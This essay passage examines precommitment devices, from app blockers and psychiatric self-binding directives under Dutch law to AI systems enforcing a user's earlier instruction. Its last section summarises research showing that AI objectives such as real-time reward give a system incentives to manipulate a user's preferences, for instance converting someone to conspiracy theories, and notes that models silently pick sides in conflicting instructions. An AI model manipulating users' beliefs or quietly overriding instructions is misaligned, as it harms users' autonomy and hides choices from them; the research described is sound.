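Phone apps that limit other apps are now perhaps the most familiar kind of precommitment. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes how hard it is to decide how strict these apps should be. Apple's Screen Time lets people dismiss a limit with a tap, so they often do. The program Freedom blocks websites with no override, which works better until frustrated users abandon it. Users of another tool, HabitLab, tended to start with its hard settings and drift to easier ones, though they still had some hope of going back.

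Lukoff and colleagues tested a compromise on 46 Americans who wanted to change how they used YouTube. Each participant spent a week with an app that opened on recommended videos, and a week with one that opened on a search bar and hid the recommendations. In the third week they had a version that let them switch between the two. They rated each on a seven-point scale:

| | Recommendations first | Search first | Free to switch |
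|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Fit with personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Minutes used in the week | 117 | 145 | 107 |

The version that people could escape with a single tap did at least as well as the one they couldn't, although only its advantage in satisfaction was statistically clear. Lukoff and colleagues think it worked by keeping distractions off the screen until people asked for them. One participant realised how much of his viewing autoplay had caused only after he lost it. The search version didn't reduce viewing time, but people felt they had spent the time better. In research on saving and spending, however, strategies that people set up beforehand have worked about as well as those they use in the moment.

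The comparison slightly overstates the switch's benefit. Everyone tried the version with the switch last, and the researchers had deliberately made the recommendations version distracting by adding the word "viral" to every search. The recommendations also weren't personalized, whereas a real digital mind would know what Ana likes and could give her a good reason to press the switch.

Ana could still borrow the idea by turning off the digital mind's notifications, making its manner less warm, and having it discuss her money only when she raises the subject. These settings would remove many small nudges and leave her free to ask for help. Lukoff and colleagues also imagine an interface that predicts what the user needs and changes modes by itself. That would suit Ana poorly if the digital mind made the prediction, because it would be deciding when to restrain itself.

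*Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (Meenakshi, Ayinampudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter design. Students on an online programming course in India had to book two-hour study periods and could access the course only during the periods they had booked. In 25 days, 317 students made 1,862 bookings that the researchers could check. Students attended 86.8% of these, though just over a minute of activity counted as attendance, and were active for at least half the period in 54.9%. Among 180 students who had begun the course before the scheme started, study rose from 1.01 to 1.33 days a week.

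Meenakshi and colleagues did not assign students to the scheme at random, so those who kept going may have been more motivated than the rest. They contrast their result with an earlier randomised trial of 18,043 online learners, in which those invited to schedule their study time persisted no better than the others. A schedule may help only if it controls access, but the two courses differed in too many other ways to be sure.

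Two findings are relevant to when Ana should act. Students whose course included bookings from the start kept 92.1% of theirs, compared with 82.5% for those who first had five weeks of free access. Students also kept 88.8% of the bookings they made on the day, but only 62.5% of those they made two days ahead. Only 16 bookings were made two days ahead, and people who book early may differ from people who don't. Still, if intentions weaken this much in two days, Ana shouldn't expect one she wrote down two years ago to influence her much by itself.

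### Passing temptations and lasting changes

All these trials tested bindings against passing temptations rather than a lasting change of values. The savers, smokers, gym members and students presumably still held their goals after giving in, and nobody was trying to talk them out of them. A trial closer to Ana's case would have people sign a directive, assign some of them to months of conversation with a digital mind, and record who asked for release and what they thought of the refusal a year later. Until someone runs such a trial, the success of locked savings accounts is only weak evidence that her directive would work, and it is no evidence that it ought to.

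The milder methods are usually enough against passing temptations. The brief shift in priorities that Rahman and colleagues measured would probably pass overnight, so a delay until morning should be enough. Hidden notifications and an eleven o'clock lock would deal with much of the rest. If Ana still wants the same thing in the morning, the wait has delayed her by only a few hours.

A lasting change in Ana's values will still be there after any reasonable delay, and it can make a penalty seem worth accepting. The Sunday calls and avoiding signals help only before her values change. After that, only removing the option reliably holds her, but it also does the most damage if she was right to change.

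Since Viganò objects to irrevocable decisions, Ana could limit the damage by giving up only the power to make a handover permanent. Her sister would have to let the digital mind take over the bills after a 60-day wait, for a year at a time, but nobody could sign away Ana's right to take them back. This would not give Ana everything she wanted when she signed, because her sister could no longer refuse outright. If Ana later trusts the digital mind, she would get most of what she asks for, but would have to ask again every year.

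## Writing a directive that others will enforce: the psychiatric model

The 60-day wait and the yearly handover protect Ana only if her sister enforces them, perhaps years from now and over Ana's objections. Some people with bipolar disorder or psychosis already leave written instructions for others to overrule them, and the Netherlands has a legal procedure for such instructions. Ana isn't ill, but few people have more experience than these patients of making a request in writing and later fighting it.

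### Ordinary and self-binding directives

In a psychiatric advance directive, a person who is well sets down what care they want in a later crisis. They might name a drug that suits them or ask the ward to phone a brother. They can write this directive alone, whereas a patient and a treatment team write and sign a joint crisis plan. A self-binding directive is also a joint document. According to the German study *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, the person agrees in advance to involuntary admission or treatment and can't withdraw that agreement in the circumstances it covers.

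Suppose a man writes in an advance directive that he does best on quetiapine, an antipsychotic, and then refuses every drug once he becomes manic. If the directive is ordinary, the staff know which drug he used to prefer, but they must consult the general law on compulsory treatment to decide whether to medicate him. If it is self-binding, they also know that he expected to refuse and wanted them to treat him anyway.

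Such requests have often gone unenforced even when signed. Appel (2024), in *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia*, describes some American examples. An 1857 law let people with drinking problems commit themselves to a New York asylum for a year. When one of them, Walter Baker, wanted to leave early and the asylum objected, a court ordered his release. A federal court later ruled the same way in the case of Emery Lloyd, who had agreed to stay for drug treatment. Appel writes that until recently, judges viewed such agreements much like contracts to enslave oneself.

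The law still varies considerably between countries. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compares Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. In Germany, advance directives are binding, but patients cannot use them to require forced treatment under conditions they choose. In England and Wales, patients can ask in advance for an assessment under the Mental Health Act when certain symptoms appear, but two doctors and a specialist social worker must still agree that admission is necessary. Of the three countries, only the Netherlands has explicit legal rules for self-binding.

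### The Dutch procedure

The Dutch rules date from 2008, and a new act on compulsory mental health care replaced them on 1 January 2020. The government's consultation website, Internetconsultatie.nl, carries the text of the act with a proposed reform marked in. Under the existing rules, a directive goes through these steps:

1. Drafting. Anyone aged 16 or over can make a directive if they are able to weigh their own interests in the matter. They write it with the clinician responsible for their care, and an independent patients' adviser will help if they ask.
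2. Describing the trigger and the care. The directive sets out when compulsory care becomes necessary to prevent serious harm, which forms of care the person accepts and for how long at most. It also covers when the care must stop, how long the directive stays valid and which relatives or friends to contact.
3. Certifying capacity. An independent doctor, or another expert of a kind the minister has approved, states whether the person is able to weigh their interests.
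4. Signing. The patient, the clinician and the institution's medical director all sign. The medical director sends copies to the care provider and the public prosecutor, among others.
5. Deciding whether to act. Someone, usually a clinician or a medical director, applies to the public prosecutor for compulsory care. The prosecutor checks the legal criteria, which include serious harm and the lack of any voluntary or milder alternative, and then asks a judge for an authorisation.
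6. Treatment. If the judge agrees, treatment can begin. The directive sets its own maximum duration, and the medical director can end compulsory care earlier if it has served its purpose. As a general rule, according to the Dutch legal aid council's *Achtergrondinformatie zorgmachtiging*, a first authorisation lasts six months at most and later ones up to a year.
7. Changing or revoking the directive. This takes the same steps as making it, including the statement on capacity and the signatures.

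The last step makes the directive binding. Under Dutch law, a manic patient who tears up the paper hasn't revoked it, because revocation requires an expert's statement that he is able to weigh his interests. Once he regains that ability, he can get the statement and cancel the directive.

These checks take time. For ordinary authorisations, the prosecutor has four weeks to prepare the case and the judge has three weeks to rule. The Dutch health ministry's *Ketenmonitor Wvggz 2023* (2024) gives averages of 27.7 days for preparing a first authorisation and just under 13 days for the ruling. Scholten and colleagues write that authorisation based on a self-binding directive can also take more than four weeks, but a person can become severely manic within days. A mayor can order emergency care much faster, but only if serious harm is imminent, and many people write a directive to prevent their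 condition from reaching that point.

The government's draft proposal would let the clinician start the care as soon as the prosecutor files the request with the court, and continue it until the judge rules. That would save days, but the patient would be treated by force before a judge had looked at the case.

Few people use the procedure. In 2023, the Dutch prosecution service registered 250 new self-binding directives, and courts issued about three authorisations a month based on them. These authorisations made up roughly 0.2% of the 15,655 decisions courts made that year on authorisations for compulsory care.

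### What patients think of the idea

The low numbers don't seem to reflect a lack of interest among patients. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK had emailed to 20,134 people in 2017. Of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77% thought a self-binding statement was definitely or probably a good idea, 13% were neutral and 10% were against it. Among the 565 whose reasons the researchers examined, 82% were in favour, and 89% of those wrote that illness distorts their thinking.

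Only 13% of supporters mentioned practical benefits such as lowering the risk of suicide. Most argued that the decisions they made when well were their real ones. One supporter, who already gave staff permission to detain them if necessary, said "it gives back the power to me".

The headline figure probably overstates the support. Only about 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed this survey or a parallel one for carers, and those interested in advance planning were more likely to respond. Respondents first read that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged them to agree. The question was also about following a care plan in general and didn't mention forced admission. People can also like an idea without wanting it for themselves. In the same survey, 69% were in favour of having a self-binding clause in their own directive.

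Many respondents knew from experience what they were approving, though. Of those who gave reasons, 62% had spent time in hospital for their mental health and 34% had been formally detained. Past detention was somewhat more common among supporters (36%) than among opponents (25%).

About half of the 65 opponents had practical worries, such as changing their mind while well and forgetting to update the plan. 40% thought that what they want during an episode can be valid, and 40% objected that overruling it would be disrespectful or breach their rights. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Another enjoyed being manic and got a lot done, and expected a psychiatrist to press them to sign away those episodes along with the depressive ones. By contrast, a few objected because they trusted doctors to treat the symptoms in front of them and didn't want a year-old guess to get in the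 way.

The respondent who enjoyed mania is the one most like the later Ana, since both value the state that other people want to protect them from. But that respondent can decline to sign a directive, whereas Ana came to share the opponents' view only after she had signed hers.

### Disputed triggers and unread documents

The survey mostly asked people to imagine a directive. For a Dutch study also titled *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven patients who had one, 13 professionals who had worked with directives and a policy expert. The interviewees said directives gave patients more say and improved relations with staff. A directive could even prevent compulsory care, because reminding patients of what they had written sometimes persuaded them to accept help.

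Triggers were hard to judge even when patients had been ill often enough to know the signs. One patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", and she found it hard to say where that ended and mild mania began. Another patient's sister phoned the clinic to warn that the patient was getting worse. The staff replied that they had seen her the day before and nothing was wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear that the sister had been right.

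Other directives failed for more ordinary reasons. One woman had asked for medication on admission, but her outpatient team took a week to tell the ward that she had a directive. A nurse practitioner recalled a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that a patient needed treatment at once. The practitioner expected authorisation within three days, but it didn't come. One man had asked for a drug that eases the side effects of antipsychotics in place of an antipsychotic. The staff didn't comply, most likely because doing so would have gone against professional standards, and he said he was done with psychiatrists.

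Scholten and colleagues found similar benefits and practical problems in all three countries. People there also worried that relatives or professionals might pressure a patient during drafting. But they rarely raised the objections common in the philosophical literature, such as that an earlier self has no right to bind a later one. Van Melle and colleagues suggest that those objections may not apply in practice. That conclusion seems premature, because their patients had all chosen to have a directive, and someone with a deep objection to self-binding would be unlikely to choose one.

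In *Ulysses looks back*, Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026) followed one patient through the whole process. They believe it is the first case report of its kind. "Jessica", a British woman in her fifties with bipolar disorder, had been admitted to hospital four times. She was about to start a new job and wanted treatment early enough to keep it if she fell ill. Her document listed her own signs of mania, including sleeplessness, heavy spending and inviting "random people" into her life. She seemed unusually low at one drafting meeting, so the team postponed the meeting until she had recovered.

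When Jessica later became manic, she disowned the document. She said she had written it while depressed, which was partly true. But it included a note in her own words saying that her depression had lifted, and a psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity at the time. The clinicians could check her objection against these and didn't find the decision especially hard. They detained her under the Mental Health Act. Almost a year later, when she was well again, she said clinicians should follow the wishes she expressed when well. She kept the self-binding instructions and added a request that the police come only if necessary.

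At least 13 professionals dealt with Jessica during the crisis, and only two used her document, although her electronic record carried an alert telling staff to read it. Both were psychiatrists from a team with links to the research project. Jessica was willing to have her story published, so she may be more positive than other patients. Her case shows that a self-binding directive can work roughly as its author hoped, but not how often this happens.

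### Trials of milder documents

Researchers have run trials of ordinary directives and crisis plans. Appel cites two meta-analyses, which found that such documents reduced compulsory admissions by 25% and 23%. In a French trial that Tinland and colleagues published in 2022, people with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar I disorder wrote directives with help from peer workers who had experienced mental illness themselves. These patients had significantly fewer compulsory admissions than the comparison group. But CRIMSON, an English trial of joint crisis plans that Thornicroft and colleagues published in 2013, found no significant effect on compulsory admission. Stephenson and colleagues cite it as evidence that the main obstacle is getting clinicians to engage with such plans.

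An American study compared 147 people who had completed a directive with 92 who hadn't. Those who had completed one had half the odds of experiencing coercive measures such as handcuffs, seclusion and forced medication, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

None of this research tested self-binding, and its main measure of success, avoiding compulsory admissions, doesn't suit self-binding well. Someone who signs a self-binding directive is asking for compulsory admission under certain conditions. If everyone followed the directive exactly, compulsory admissions might increase, although they might also be shorter and begin before the person had lost a job or a marriage. Gergel and colleagues likewise warn against judging advance decisions purely by how many involuntary admissions they avoid. A better trial would compare what happened to each patient with what the patient had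 asked for, and ask the patient again after recovery.

### Acting while the person can still decide

The first signs of an episode often appear while the patient still has decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate the decision at hand. Clinicians who act at that point may be overruling someone who is entitled to refuse, but if they wait until the patient has clearly lost capacity, the damage may already be done. A psychiatrist told van Melle and colleagues about a patient whose directive had criteria deliberately set below the usual legal threshold, because once he reached that threshold it was too late to help him.

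Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in psychiatric care*, defend acting on a contract early, while the patient still passes the usual competence test. They argue that competence comes in degrees, so a patient who passes that test when refusing treatment may still be less competent than when they signed. They apply this to people with severe episodic illness who have spiralled and relapsed before. The restrictions would be temporary, and patients could change or cancel their contracts later. They add that allowing a harm can sometimes be as wrong as causing it.

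A difference in degree of competence does not by itself justify letting an earlier decision overrule a later one. Most people are less competent at the end of a long shift than on a quiet Sunday morning, but nobody thinks their Sunday decisions should overrule what they decide after work. The argument is much more convincing when the patient has a record of relapses and will soon be free to cancel the directive, so it seems to depend mostly on those conditions.

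Scholten and colleagues are stricter and hold that nobody may override a refusal from a patient with capacity. Most of the people Gergel and colleagues surveyed seem to have assumed something similar. They described a distinct shift from clear to distorted thinking, and treated the loss of capacity as the reason for using a directive. Only 12 of the 565 worried that it might be hard to confirm that the person had lost capacity. Gergel and colleagues find this reassuring, but it may only mean that most supporters were picturing a severe episode rather than the uncertain days before one.

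Academics are more divided. A review of 50 papers, which King's College London summarised in *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives* (2023), found that 76% argued that self-binding promotes patients' autonomy, while 52% raised the concern that it diminishes it. Many papers made both points. The review also found doubts in 42% of the papers about whether anyone could manage the process.

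The argument from degrees doesn't help Ana's sister. If Ana's competence has changed since she signed, two years with a digital mind may well have raised it, because she now knows more about what she is deciding.

### The objection from disability rights

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities would reject this procedure. As Gergel and colleagues explain, the committee wants states to abolish involuntary treatment and the assessment of mental capacity. It regards mental capacity as a "highly controversial" concept that depends on social and political context. In its view, taking away someone's legal right to make decisions because they decide badly is discrimination and breaches their right to equal recognition before the law. The committee supports advance planning, but if no one may find that a patient has lost capacity, it is hard to see how a plan could prevail over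 what the patient says at the time.

Gergel and colleagues reply that many patients themselves say they lose the ability to decide, and want to use their legal powers while they have them. On this view, a directive helps people exercise their legal capacity rather than taking it away. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that involuntary treatment always wrongs the patient. It is weaker when a patient signed under family pressure, or never signed anything and is treated by force anyway, because other patients can't waive that person's rights.

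Dutch law offers self-binding only for care connected with a mental disorder, so it treats people with a diagnosis differently from everyone else. A directive about digital minds would be open to anyone, so that part of the objection wouldn't apply to Ana's. The other part would apply more strongly, because her sister would be overriding someone whose capacity nobody disputes. Describing Ana's trust in the digital mind as a kind of illness would bring her case closer to the psychiatric model, but then anyone who came to like these systems more than their relatives did could be diagnosed too.

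### What Ana can borrow

Much of the Dutch procedure would still improve Ana's directive. Her sister is currently supposed to notice that something has changed, decide whether it matters, and refuse. In the Netherlands, several people share those jobs. The Dutch patient's sister was a better witness than the clinic because she had seen it happen before, but that wasn't a reason for her to make the decision too. Ana could let her sister raise the alarm and leave the decision to someone with no stake in the outcome, such as a lawyer who doesn't take advice from the same digital mind.

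The trigger should be something that both the directive's author and its enforcer can check, such as "when I ask to give anyone new control of more than $5,000" or "when I have made two medical decisions in a row without telling my sister". A trigger like "when the digital mind has too much influence over me" would start an argument about whether it had been met. Checkable triggers will sometimes apply to sensible behaviour, so they should lead to a conversation or a review before a refusal.

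An independent person could meet Ana alone before she signs, and record that she understood the document and that nobody had pushed her into it. Her sister should stay out of the room because the directive gives her sister a good deal of power, and so should any digital mind Ana already uses. In the study that Jessica joined, drafting took an average of 38 minutes with a facilitator and 78 minutes with a clinician, which is not much for a document that might govern someone's savings.

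Ana also needs to find out who would obey her directive. Her bank will probably follow her latest instructions, whatever she once wrote to her sister, unless she has set up a trust or another arrangement the bank must recognise. Her doctor will normally follow her current wishes while she is competent. Both should get copies, with a date by which Ana has to renew the directive, because most of Jessica's clinicians didn't read hers despite an alert on her file.

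### What Ana doesn't have

One of the Dutch patients said she learned something from each episode of illness and could then make her directive more detailed. Ana had no episodes to learn from when she signed hers, and she may never get a chance to improve the wording.

Ana's warning signs are also harder to interpret. Jessica's sleeplessness and spending were useful signs because they had preceded her earlier episodes. If Ana stops phoning her sister about money, her sister has no earlier episode to help her judge whether to worry.

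Ana may also never recover and be able to look back, which was the problem with Hallich's proposal. Jessica asked for the treatment beforehand, rejected it while manic and approved of it afterwards, so her clinicians had her agreement from before and after the episode. Ana's sister has only Ana's agreement from before. When Jessica challenged her document, the clinicians could look up whether her depression had lifted. If Ana says that she signed hers before she knew what living with a digital mind was like, she will be right, since the directive dates from before then.

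Under the Dutch rule on revoking, Ana could quickly put the digital mind in charge by getting an expert to certify her capacity and signing the revocation. The rule keeps a patient's directive in force during an episode, until they are well enough to reconsider it, but it would barely delay Ana. If her sister wanted to enforce the directive even after a valid revocation, she would have to defend holding a competent woman to her word for as long as that woman disagreed with it.

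The psychiatric model fits some other people much better. One example would be a man who has twice spent several weeks talking with a digital mind for most of the night, given away thousands of dollars because of those conversations, and been horrified a month later. He knows the early signs, his wife can recognise them, and both times he returned to his earlier view without anyone forcing him. He could ask her to hold his bank cards for three weeks the next time he stops sleeping. Afterwards, she could ask him whether she had done the right thing.

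## Giving an AI system the job of enforcing an earlier instruction

The wife who takes her husband's bank cards will have to judge whether he has stopped sleeping or only had two bad nights, and whether the $300 he wants for a plumber is really for a plumber. Waldron's drinker also depends on someone else's judgment. Whoever holds his car keys decides how drunk he is and whether a sick child is reason enough to give them back. A timer on the ignition would have held him to his own earlier decision. Giving the keys to a friend replaces his judgment with the friend's, which may be no better if the friend has been drinking too.

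Ana's sister is in that friend's position if she also talks with the digital mind. An AI system might seem safer because it is available at midnight, doesn't dread a quarrel with Ana, and can reread her directive every time she asks for something. But Ana would need to know whether it would follow the directive, and what else it might do to her while enforcing it.

### Friends, trustees and machines

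Ana wants an enforcer whom the digital mind can't easily influence, who gains nothing from the outcome, and who will still do the job in several years. The candidates fall short in different places:

| Enforcer | Exposure to the influence | Stake in the outcome | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister or old friend | High if they use the same system, and Ana can plead with them | May want to keep their role, or to keep the peace | Gives in, or loses touch with Ana |
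| Lawyer, trustee or bank | Lower, because they seldom hear from Ana | Fees, and fear of a lawsuit | Acts slowly, or follows Ana's latest valid instruction |
| The digital mind itself | It is the source | Its developer gains if Ana relies on it more | Reads the directive in its own favour |
| A separate AI system | Reads whatever Ana writes, perhaps with the digital mind's help | Its developer wants satisfied customers | Obeys the latest message, or behaves differently after an update |
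| A simple lock or timer | None | None | Can't recognise an emergency |

Institutions are hard to influence but slow, as Dutch patients waiting for clinicians and courts have found. A trustee who hears from Ana once a year may miss the change. A separate AI system could check every request as it came in. But the digital mind could help Ana word her requests so that they seemed to fall outside the directive, and she could keep trying new wordings until one worked.

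Machine enforcers would also tend to fail together. Human enforcers differ, so tears that sway Ana's sister might not sway somebody else's. But if an argument gets one copy of a widely used model to release its user, it will probably work on the other copies too.

### Which self a system should satisfy

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), an early formal treatment of the problem, opens with a request much like Ana's. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard all that and order fast food.

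In a second version of the story, the developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly but feeling content, and she approves of what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her when she made the original request.

Researchers often model an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the AI takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with some probability. A reward function gives each step a score, and the AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

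Carroll and colleagues also let the person's way of scoring change, in a model they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. The person's state of mind, θ, includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person judges an action. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world.

The same step can now have several scores, one for each state of mind the person might be in. If no policy is best by all of them, someone has to decide which scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing so:

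| Objective | What the AI tries to maximise |
|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's score from the person as they are at that step |
| Final reward | Every step's score from the person as they are at the end |
| Initial reward | Every step's score from the person as they were at the start |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step's score from the person as they would probably have been by then without the AI |
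| Constrained real-time reward | The real-time score, using only policies that leave the person's preferences to develop as they would have without the AI |
| Myopic reward | The score for the next step alone |
| Privileged reward | Every step's score from one state of mind that somebody has picked as the right one |
| ParetoUD | Nothing, unless every self the person could become rates the policy at least as highly as inaction |

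The first three differ only in whose state of mind goes into the formula. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the world at step *t*, *a*ₜ the AI's action and *n* the number of steps. With each sum running from *t* = 0 to *n* − 1, the AI maximises the expected value of:

- real-time reward: Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θₜ)
- initial reward: Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θ₀)
- final reward: Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θₙ)

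An AI system following a directive like Ana's would optimize for something close to the initial reward. Carroll and colleagues say that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to the real-time reward. They liken the usual training of chatbots on human ratings to the final reward, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

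In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking such theories. If the AI shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. If it then stops, he goes back to disliking them. The original Bob scores a step with conspiracy theories at −100 and a step without them at 10. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores a step with them at 100 and a step without them at −100.

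Suppose the AI shows him conspiracy theories at every step. By the real-time measure, it loses 100 once and then gains 100 a step, which makes 100*n* − 200 in total. Doing nothing earns 10*n*. The totals for a few lengths are:

| Steps | Conspiracies, real-time | Conspiracies, initial | Conspiracies, final | Doing nothing, by any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | 100 | 10 |
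| 2 | 0 | −200 | 200 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | −300 | 300 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

Converting Bob scores higher on the real-time measure if the AI plans three or more steps ahead. It scores higher on the final measure even over a single step, because only the converted Bob judges the outcome. Only on the initial measure does the AI score higher by not converting him.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and can't return from the second to the first. An AI that maximises real-time scores and plans far enough ahead will influence the person to enter the second state if their long-run average score would be higher there than the best the AI could achieve without the influence. The AI doesn't need to intend any harm. It would influence Ana, for example, if she would be more content trusting the digital mind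 than trusting her sister.

Making the system plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a news feed optimized only for the next click. It shows clickbait because the user's disappointment with the feed comes later.

### What goes wrong with obeying the first self

So far, the example favours Ana's directive, but the outcome changes if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts work. The AI must then satisfy the preferences he has at that point, so it will feed him conspiracy theories indefinitely. If he recovers his old views and asks it to stop, it will convert him again, because his current wishes don't count. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time might not help, since a man kept in that state may just repeat that he likes it.

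An AI would likewise hold Ana to a handover if she wrote her instructions only after two years with the digital mind.

Refusing a request also differs from maximising a score. Ana's sister has done her job if she says no when Ana asks for the handover. An AI that maximised the first Ana's score would do even better if Ana never asked, so it would have a reason to influence how she felt about her sister, even though Ana had set it up to protect her preferences from another machine's influence.

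An example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit shows that obeying a person's earlier self may not even preserve that self. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he would then dislike the life and score it at −10 per step. An AI that served the original Derek would push him into poetry anyway and keep him there.

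Suppose Ana told an AI system to keep her family at the centre of her life. It might talk her into moving in with her sister, and after that she might never want to see her sister again. An instruction that only forbids something, such as a transfer of more than $5,000, gives the system much less freedom to change her life.

### Measuring influence against doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues judge whether an AI influenced someone by comparing the person's preferences with how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Any policy that makes those preferences develop differently counts as influence, even if the change was a side effect.

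This definition is clear but hard to apply to Ana, because her sister can't tell whether Ana would have changed anyway. It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for a system that already pays her bills. If it stopped, her bills would go unpaid and her opinion of the system would probably change. Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline is hard to pin down in practice.

A person's preferences also do not always develop best without an AI's influence. An AI tutor or therapist would be useless if it left people exactly as they would have been without it. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, forbidding all influence leaves inaction as the only option.

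### Acting only when every self agrees

ParetoUD is meant to permit good influence without deciding which self is right. A policy π passes if its expected score for every state of mind θ the person could reach is at least that of inaction. If several policies pass, the AI must choose one for which no other passing policy scores higher for one self without scoring lower for another.

In Bob's case, the rule permits only inaction because the original Bob objects to every conspiracy theory. The rule often permits no action, because the more a person's possible selves disagree, the fewer actions they can all accept. Ana's two selves disagree about the very question she wants an enforcer to decide.

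The rule favors whichever self prefers the status quo, even though it sounds neutral. The converted Bob scores silence at −100, but he can't veto it because inaction is always allowed. Likewise, the Ana who wants the digital mind in charge could veto a change but not the existing arrangement she is complaining about.

The rule can also select a policy that most people would want to think twice about. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two. An AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and ends up drinking two. The rule selects this policy because every possible version of Charlie prefers the outcome to inaction. But his score at each step falls from −1 to −5, since he now worries and still misses his target. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to judge.

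Their most useful example for Ana may be Diana, who is lying tired on the couch with her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want it to, but once she is energised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Her scores are identical to Bob's, so an objective based only on the scores has to treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would want an AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. To distinguish them, a system would need information that the scores leave out, such as whether the influence was honest or what Diana thinks of exercise on an ordinary day. Ana's sister faces the same difficulty, but she has the advantage of knowing Ana.

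Later work has built on the model but has not settled whose scores should count. *Moral Change or Noise* (2025) treats it as an open challenge to decide which of a person's changing moral preferences an AI should follow. Kanwal and Tran find ParetoUD too cautious because it would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. They would let a system try to improve a person's well-being within limits on how it may change that person. One limit caps the conflict the system may create between layers of the person's preferences, such as between Ana's wish for less paperwork and her commitment to her family. Another caps how strongly the person, looking back from their final state of mind, would reject what happened.

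The second limit has the same weakness as the final reward, since a system could satisfy it by changing the person so that they approve. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from the limits on manipulation that Kanwal and Tran also want. They describe their proposal as a sketch, and a system would still have to infer from Ana's behaviour which preferences she holds in each layer.

### What current systems do with an earlier instruction

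Developers of today's AI assistants publish rules for conflicts between old and new instructions, and the assistants don't run any of these eight calculations. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that gives each instruction a level of authority, depending on whether it comes from OpenAI, a developer who builds on its models, or a user. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 edition, says that when instructions at the same level conflict, explicit ones override implicit ones, and after that, later ones override earlier ones.

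Ana's directive and her request for a handover are both explicit, and both come from a user, so under that rule the assistant follows the request. This is a sensible default for everyday changes of mind, such as how to word an email. It also means that a user can't make a Ulysses contract with such an assistant just by telling it to ignore her later requests.

Her directive might hold better if an app's developer put it in the app's own instructions, which outrank a user's. Her later messages then shouldn't override it, though she could still switch to another app. She would also need to check which rules cover the model behind the app. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it.

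Models don't always follow the rules their developers publish. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label*, gave 14 openly available models conflicting instructions, such as different ways of naming the fields in a file. The instructions came from sources including an operator's policy, a user and a saved note from an earlier session.

Which instruction the models followed depended heavily on the order of the instructions and whether they shared a message. When the user's line and the saved note were in one message, models followed whichever came first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. When the two were in separate messages, models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. When an operator's policy came first and conflicted with a later line, every Qwen model followed the later line in most cases, although the policy was in the system message,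 which is supposed to have the highest authority. OpenAI's open models followed the policy in most of the cases where they followed any instruction.

Whether Ana's saved directive prevails could therefore depend on how an app's programmers happened to paste it in. She might not notice, since by a keyword count, models flagged or hedged the conflict in at most 2.92% of their replies to conflicting pairs. A model that silently picks a side is a poor enforcer, although these conflicts were over small technical choices and a model might take more care over someone's savings.

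### Who may release an AI from a promise

Ana could avoid some of this by having the AI make its promise to somebody else. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) study assistants that serve a whole team. An assistant promises one member that it will do something, such as book a room once the agenda is final, and someone later tries to cancel. They hold that only the member who received the promise, or someone authorised by that member or by the operator's policy, can release the assistant from it, so a manager cannot do so on rank alone.

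On this view, Ana could release an assistant that had made its promise to her, much as Odysseus could have released his crew if he hadn't ruled it out beforehand. If the assistant instead promised Ana's sister, at Ana's request, not to move more than $5,000 without the sister's agreement, only the sister could release it, even though the money is Ana's. This is what Ana asked for in her directive.

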